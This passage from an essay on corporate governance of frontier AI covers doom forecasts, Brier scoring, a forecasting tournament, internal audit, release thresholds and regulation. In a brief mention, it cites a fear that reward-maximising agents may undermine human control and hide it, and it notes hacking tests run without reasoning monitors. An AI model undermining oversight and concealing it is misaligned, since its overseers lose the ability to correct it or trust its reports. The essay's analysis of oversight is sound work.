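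Other people's estimates of the chance of AI doom range from almost nothing to near certainty. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, cites the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who says 99.99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who says 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Scribner also charts a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% from false information. "Catastrophic" presumably includes much milder harm in the survey than in Hubinger's forecast.

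Insiders and outsiders may also interpret the same number differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, while almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug. A director who has worked in aviation will probably take 10% as a failure rate and ask how to lower it. If the number mostly reflects uncertainty, she would do better to ask what evidence would reduce that uncertainty. She could also follow up on another remark of Hubinger's, that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control, since a board can ask for a plan and judge whether it has received one.

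In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks people to discuss AI's risks soberly and to avoid a quasi-religious "doomerism". His own figure would help them do so if he specified which event it refers to and over what period.

These numbers all estimate the risk in a world with every developer in it, so a board can't use them to work out how much its own decision would change that risk. Amodei says that Anthropic's actions lower the probability of collapse more than they raise it. His directors need that comparison, but the summary of his interview gives no figure for the difference, and he has an obvious interest in the answer.

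### How forecasters keep score

Weather forecasters have a standard way to check probabilities, the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the squared difference between that number and the forecast probability. A forecaster's score is her average over many events, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

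Suppose two members of a safety team, Ana and Ben, each forecast three events for the coming quarter.

| Event | Happened? | Ana's forecast | Ana's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tester gets past the new filter | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| The next model does worse at virology | No | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| A contractor leaks a test question | No | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
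| Average | | | 0.02 | | 0.16 |

Ben was on the right side of 50% every time, but Ana was more confident and scored better. Her confidence carried a risk, because if the filter had held, her first forecast would have scored 0.81. On average, a forecaster scores best by stating exactly what she believes, without exaggerating or being too cautious.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes works poorly for rare events. An error in a probability worsens the average score by the square of the error, so a team that says 0% when the truth is 1% loses only 0.0001 per forecast on average. Luck would hide a difference that small unless the team had made an enormous number of forecasts.

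When a catastrophe can happen only once, the Brier score, where lower is better, can favor the less accurate forecaster. Suppose Christiano gives a 15% chance of catastrophe in the next three years and a skeptic gives 1%. If nothing happens, the skeptic scores better, 0.0001 to Christiano's 0.0225. But even if 15% was exactly right, there was an 85% chance of that outcome. If the catastrophe happens, Christiano scores better, 0.72 to 0.98, but too late for a board to use the result.

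Three quiet years would be weak evidence. A director who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should afterwards give Christiano a 46% chance. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 60 quiet years for the odds against him to reach 20 to 1.

### What happened when forecasters argued about catastrophe

Researchers can score people's forecasts on nearer-term questions and see whether the accurate forecasters agree about catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, counts 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading each other. The table gives their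 median forecasts for the period to 2100. A catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

The groups were further apart on AI, in percentage points, than on any other danger, and few people changed their minds. The format may be part of the reason. Participants recalled writing to largely anonymous teammates in comment threads, and said that many notes looked hasty and that a reply could take more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out. Directors who can question each other in person might do better.

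In a smaller follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Answering even one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. A board therefore probably can't count on evidence from the next few years to settle the matter.

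Neither group is an obvious authority. About 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about extinction from AI. The experts' median estimate may therefore be higher than that of AI specialists in general. The superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, which may be little preparation for forecasting to 2100.

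The form of the question can matter too. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. One of its staff thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested them. Numbers avoid much of the confusion that words cause, but a board comparing several people's estimates should still collect them all in the same form.

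By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
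| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the Olympiad result is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts' forecast has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' forecast has a score of 0.95. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

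Directors can't use this record to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to believe. The experts were less wrong about AI, but the four outcomes all reflect the same surprise, that models improved faster than people expected, and rapid progress doesn't prove that the models are dangerous. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had expected too much of green technology. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

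Boards can learn something about nearer forecasts from it. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and a program that simply extended the current trend also beat the individuals. When a board paper predicts what the next model will be able to do, it should show the trend and the median of several people's forecasts alongside the writer's own view.

### When the disagreement affects a decision

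A board may not have to decide which group is right. In the earlier example, a six-week delay costs $60 million. If the directors value a life at only $1 million, a catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's eight billion people would do $800 trillion of harm. The delay is then worthwhile if it removes more than about one part in 1.6 million of a 12% risk, or one part in 280,000 of a 2.1% risk. A director who thinks it would remove even a thousandth of the risk should vote for it whichever estimate is right.

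This arithmetic justifies too much, because it would also justify another delay six weeks later, and so on forever. It also holds only if the delay makes the world safer. It might not, since a less careful rival could take the lead, or patients could wait longer for drugs that the model would have helped to find. The directors should therefore spend most of their time on what a precaution would change. Nobody can measure the overall probability of catastrophe, but engineers can at least test whether a new filter stops more attacks.

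### Committees, auditors and outside reviewers

People who think boards can judge these risks argue that a specialist committee with independent help could judge whether the people who assess AI risks use sound methods, without estimating the danger itself. Similarly, few directors of a drug company could design a clinical trial, but they can find out whether the patients knew which pill they were taking.

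*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends that boards get help from an internal audit team, as is common in banking. The team works inside the company but independently of senior management, and it reports directly to the board, usually through the audit committee. The staff who build a product manage its risks from day to day, risk specialists advise and challenge them, and the auditors examine how well both groups do their work. The head of internal audit then tells the board how far to trust what the chief risk officer tells it about the size of a risk.

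Schuett suggests that auditors at an AI developer could ask which tests the company had decided not to run. They could try to predict later test results from earlier ones, to learn how much the tests reveal. They could sit in when staff discuss a worrying result, because people who built a model may want to explain the result away. They could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company follows its own safety framework. An engineer whose manager wanted to release a model despite signs of danger could go to the auditors in confidence, without leaking secrets.

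Schuett found no sign that any frontier developer had such a team when he wrote, though a company might have one without saying so. Studies he cites from other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. The links are mostly correlations, and fraud is a risk auditors have long known how to look for.

Auditors can confirm that staff followed a procedure, but they may not be able to tell whether it would detect the danger. Schuett concedes that there is no established method for auditing frontier AI, that few people know both fields, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. Extra reports can also tire directors, which auditors call assurance fatigue. In the worst case, a clean audit makes a board more confident in a bad test.

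Still, several known failures at AI companies were ordinary failures that an auditor could have found without estimating any probabilities. Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off on its contractors' platforms, and OpenAI ran hacking tests without the monitors that read its models' reasoning. Someone with a complete list of tests and safeguards might have caught either gap. Outside reviewers can also check a company's argument, as METR did when it found one of Anthropic's ratings poorly supported. To address the shortage of skills, Schuett proposes hiring both auditors and AI specialists and training each group in the other's subject.

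He expects audits to delay some releases, perhaps by months, but thinks this could be in a developer's interest. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example shows that haste can be expensive, though people notice an embarrassing demonstration much sooner than most safety failures.

A board could test internal audit by asking a few trusted staff to plant ten harmless faults in the company's records and practice tests, such as a switched-off monitor or a bad result missing from a summary. It could then count how many the auditors reported to the directors. If a well-staffed team with full access found only two or three, or if executives talked it out of reporting others it had found, the directors would have little reason to trust it to find and report real faults.

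### Thresholds fixed in advance

A well-informed board might still judge badly in the week before a launch, when customers are waiting and executives are impatient. It could instead decide months earlier which result would stop a release. For example, the directors might agree to delay any model that helps at least 8 of 20 untrained volunteers write a workable plan for growing a pathogen. They would then only have to check the result against that number, so a slanted board paper would have less influence on them, and executives couldn't see the result first and then call the risk "low". OpenAI's new rule that staff must normally pause an activity after a severe alert applies the same idea to engineers on call.

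Even with a threshold, the test result depends partly on chance. If the model would really help 50% of such people, well above the threshold, 20 volunteers might still happen to do badly. The table shows how often the rule would stop a release with 20 volunteers, and with 100 volunteers and a limit of 40.

| Share of people the model would really help | Stopped, with 20 volunteers | Stopped, with 100 volunteers |
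|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 2% |
| 50% | 87% | 98% |

With the small test, the company would release the more dangerous model 13% of the time. The board can reduce both kinds of error by paying for a larger test, and it can decide to do so before anyone knows the result.

Choosing what to measure is harder, as an exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 showed. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. If a model gave the next two words of a passage probabilities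 of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4, as though the model had been choosing among four equally likely words.

A developer can calculate perplexity over millions of words, so chance affects it much less than it affects a test on 20 volunteers. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. He also thought it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Kaplan still published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate.

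His point about reinforcement learning is especially serious if Christiano is right to fear that training agents to get as much reward as they can may motivate them to undermine human control and hide that they have done so. A limit on perplexity could encourage this kind of training.

Critics can also say that thresholds only move the hard judgment to an earlier date. A board has no past catastrophe to help it decide whether the limit should be 8 volunteers or 4. And a company can change a limit as its models approach it, though Anthropic gave technical reasons when it revised one of its own limits in 2026.

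A defender of thresholds would reply that a rough limit set in advance is better than a new argument before every launch. Directors can also make limits harder to change, for example by applying each revision only to models whose training has not begun. But they should lose confidence in the thresholds if serious incidents keep involving models that were below all of them. They should also record every revision, along with the test results the company had when it asked for the change. If most revisions raised a limit that the next model was about to cross, the thresholds would not be restraining the company.

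### Leaving the decision to governments

The most pessimistic view of boards is that commercial pressure would outweigh even a perfect report. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a post that accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". In a television interview carried by TPT, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar explained that Coxon had concluded that no company, not only Anthropic, could do this work safely amid commercial competition and a race with China, and that governments had to step in. After OpenAI's crisis of 2023, the law professor Roberto Tallarita had reached a related conclusion in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, arguing that even inventive corporate structures would have trouble restraining the profit motive.

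The argument doesn't depend on anyone misleading the directors. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and delaying a model's release would cost it $20 billion but remove a 1% chance of a disaster. The disaster would destroy the company and do $10 trillion of harm to other people. The delay would save stockholders an expected $10 billion, which is less than it costs them, but it would save everyone together an expected $110 billion. Directors who understood all of this and cared only about stockholders would release the model without delay.

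Some AI companies have tried to change what their directors care about. OpenAI's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety, and the chair of its safety committee has testified that the committee delayed releases. In the Bloomberg interview, Amodei said that Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from public release because of the risk of cyberattacks, and that this had hurt the company commercially. However, that is his own account, and Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. A company short of money might have chosen differently.

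Governments have weaknesses too. They have no more past catastrophes to learn from than boards do, and they usually know less about the models. They also compete with each other. According to Axios, when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could step in to stop an out-of-control AI, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. Even with a clear estimate of the risk, a regulator can fail to act in time, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

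But a government can stop every developer in its territory at once, so a cautious company needn't lose customers to a reckless one in the same country. In a democracy, the people who would suffer from a disaster can also vote on who makes the decision, while outsiders have no say in choosing a company's board. Dealing with foreign competition would still require agreements between countries, which Christiano also thinks are necessary.

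Christiano and Schuett both see a role for boards and governments. Christiano doesn't think the AI industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he joined a board because he believes developers can do a great deal by themselves. Schuett says that developers should not "grade their own homework", and he expects regulation that may require internal audit. Their position is more convincing than relying on boards or governments alone, because a regulator would depend on much of the same information as a board. If engineers' warnings don't reach the directors, they probably won't reach the regulator either.

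The claim that commercial pressure defeats any report would be much weaker if even one board read a frank assessment and held back its company's best model for six months while competitors released theirs, and if its members kept their seats and the company kept most of its staff. The case for governments would be weaker if a regulator with the power to block releases approved every one over the objections of its own experts.
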